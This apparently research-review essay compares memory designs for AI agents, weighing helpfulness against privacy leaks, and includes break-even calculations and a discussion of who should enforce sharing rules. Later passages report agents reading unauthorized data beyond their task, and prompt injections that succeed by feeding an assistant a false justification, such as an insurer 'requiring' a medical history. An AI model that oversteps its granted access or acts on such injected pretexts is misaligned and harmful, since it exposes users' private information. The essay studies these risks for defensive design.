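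The checker could only pass or withhold whole entries. Withheld entries stayed in storage but never entered the agent's context, so this condition is a form of withholding in which the decision is made at the time of the task.

Checked recall lowered helpfulness by 24.6 percentage points compared with full context, but 19.8 of those points came from MilaMem's retrieval, before any check. The check itself lowered helpfulness by only 4.8 points and accounted for most of the reduction in leaks. It also reduced the average number of private facts in messages that leaked, from about 1.9 with full context to about 1.4. Goel and colleagues did not try the same check on a memory that supplied everything, an approach that might have kept more of the helpfulness.

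### Break-even points

The best arrangement depends on how bad a leak is. Let a helpful message be worth 1 and a leak cost c. The average score per task is then:

- with everything in context, 0.947 − 0.690c;
- with checked recall, 0.701 − 0.318c;
- with no memory, 0.339 − 0.029c.

If c is the harm of one leak relative to the benefit of one helpful message, full access and checked recall score the same when c = (0.947 − 0.701) / (0.690 − 0.318), or about 0.66. Checked recall and no memory score the same when c is about 1.25. Full access is therefore best when c is below 0.66, checked recall is best between 0.66 and 1.25, and no memory is best above 1.25. MilaMem without the check is never the best of the four.

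| Cost of a leak (c) | Everything in context | Checked recall | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 2 | −0.43 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

Checked recall did best on the share of messages that were helpful without a leak. That measure implicitly counts a leak as no worse than an unhelpful message, which may be reasonable for a slightly embarrassing detail but not for a diagnosis.

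The break-even points also vary with the kind of message, as the same calculation shows for three of the nine areas in the test.

| Kind of message | Full access is best | Checked recall is best | No memory is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Below 0.32 | 0.32 to 1.72 | Above 1.72 |
| Hospitality | Below 0.63 | 0.63 to 1.16 | Above 1.16 |
| Friends | Below 0.81 | Never | Above 0.81 |

In healthcare, agents with checked recall leaked information in 28% of tasks, compared with 78% for agents with full context, and most of their messages remained helpful. In messages to friends, agents with checked recall still leaked information in 54% of tasks, and only 57% of their messages were helpful, compared with 88% for agents with full context. These figures are rough because each area had only 69 to 143 tasks.

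All the break-even points come from one run of one agent model, and a better checker or a more careful agent would change them. The researchers did not compare their judge models with human judges or confirm the labels for what each message could properly contain. Unlike many everyday tasks, every task in the test included private information that the agent could leak.

The calculation also treats every leak as equally harmful, whether a message reveals one minor preference or three medical facts. If harm were counted per leaked fact instead, full access would be best when the harm per fact is below about 0.27, and checked recall would be best from there up to about 0.89.

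The calculation also treats every failure to help as equally harmful. Most people would probably rate the harm of leaking a diagnosis well above 1.16, which would favour giving a restaurant assistant no memory. But that assistant would not know about the user's nut allergy and could suggest a dangerous meal, which the calculation counts as just another unhelpful message. The user does better by applying the rule to each item separately, since it may favour sharing the allergy but withholding the diagnosis.

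### Who should decide

Somebody has to apply the rule. Goel and colleagues argue that this should be the memory system and not the agent doing the task, for three reasons:

- Stored information outlasts any one agent, so deletion requests and time limits still need enforcing after the agent has finished.
- A user may let many agents use the same memory. If each agent decides for itself, the information is only as safe as the least careful one allows.
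- An agent will use whatever helps it complete its task, and the material it reads can manipulate it.

It makes sense to give long-term duties to the memory system, since it lasts, but current memory systems perform them badly. MilaMem carried out 47% of requests to delete a fact, Letta carried out 19%, and the other three systems carried out none, partly because the test setup gave them little or no means to do so. Even MilaMem only hides a deleted fact from searches and keeps it in a log.

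The researchers also tested whether a checker could enforce a user's ban on storing one kind of information. It blocked 81 of 96 forbidden facts. But when the ban covered a different subject, it still blocked health facts in half the cases. An assistant told not to keep legal information could therefore also fail to record a user's nut allergy.

The argument about careless agents holds only if the agents get the information from the memory system. An assistant with its own access to the user's email can find the doctor's letter there, even if the memory system withholds it. A central check also applies the same policy to every agent, so a mistake in the policy affects them all. The HEAMS tests involved one agent at a time, so they provide no evidence either way.

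The evidence that agents take more than they need is stronger. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the models that completed over 90% of their tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, most often by reading unauthorized data. In the paper's example, an agent drafting a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox. Overstepping was mostly unnecessary, since on 86% of tasks at least one run succeeded without it. These rates do not describe everyday work, because the researchers kept only tasks that had drawn agents toward shortcuts in trial runs.

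Agents can also be manipulated. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested an email assistant that resisted more than 99% of fixed attacks. When they adapted the attacks to give the assistant a false picture of the situation, 96.7% succeeded.

Their explanation applies to memory systems too. An attacker can always invent circumstances that would justify a request if true, and a rule strict enough to reject every such story will also reject some honest requests. Suppose a restaurant persuades the assistant that the restaurant's insurer requires a full medical history. If the assistant passes this reason on to the memory system, the system can't verify it either. HEAMS did not test this, because its software searched the memory using the user's own request, before the agent had written anything.

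Goel and colleagues also did not give the working agent the same written policy to apply itself, so their results show that a check helps, but not that the memory system is the best place for it. The agent has more information about what the task requires, but a separate checker should be less likely to favour the task over the user's privacy.

A checker can also withhold too much. A developer who judges a memory system only by its leaks will probably undervalue sharing, as the WMD Commission said intelligence agencies tend to do. The HEAMS policy of withholding whenever the checker is unsure is based only on p · H, the expected harm of disclosure. That policy is sensible for a salary, which a restaurant doesn't need to know, but dangerous for an allergy.

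*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) suggests that the user could settle the uncertain cases. It compared people's decisions about smartphone app permissions with language models' decisions, and estimated that the models decided well in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the type of task. Users are an imperfect standard, though. When users reconsidered decisions on which they and the model had disagreed, they preferred the model's choice 49% of the time. A request for the user's approval should therefore state what the agent would read and how it would use it, as in "May I check your medical file for foods the restaurant should avoid?"
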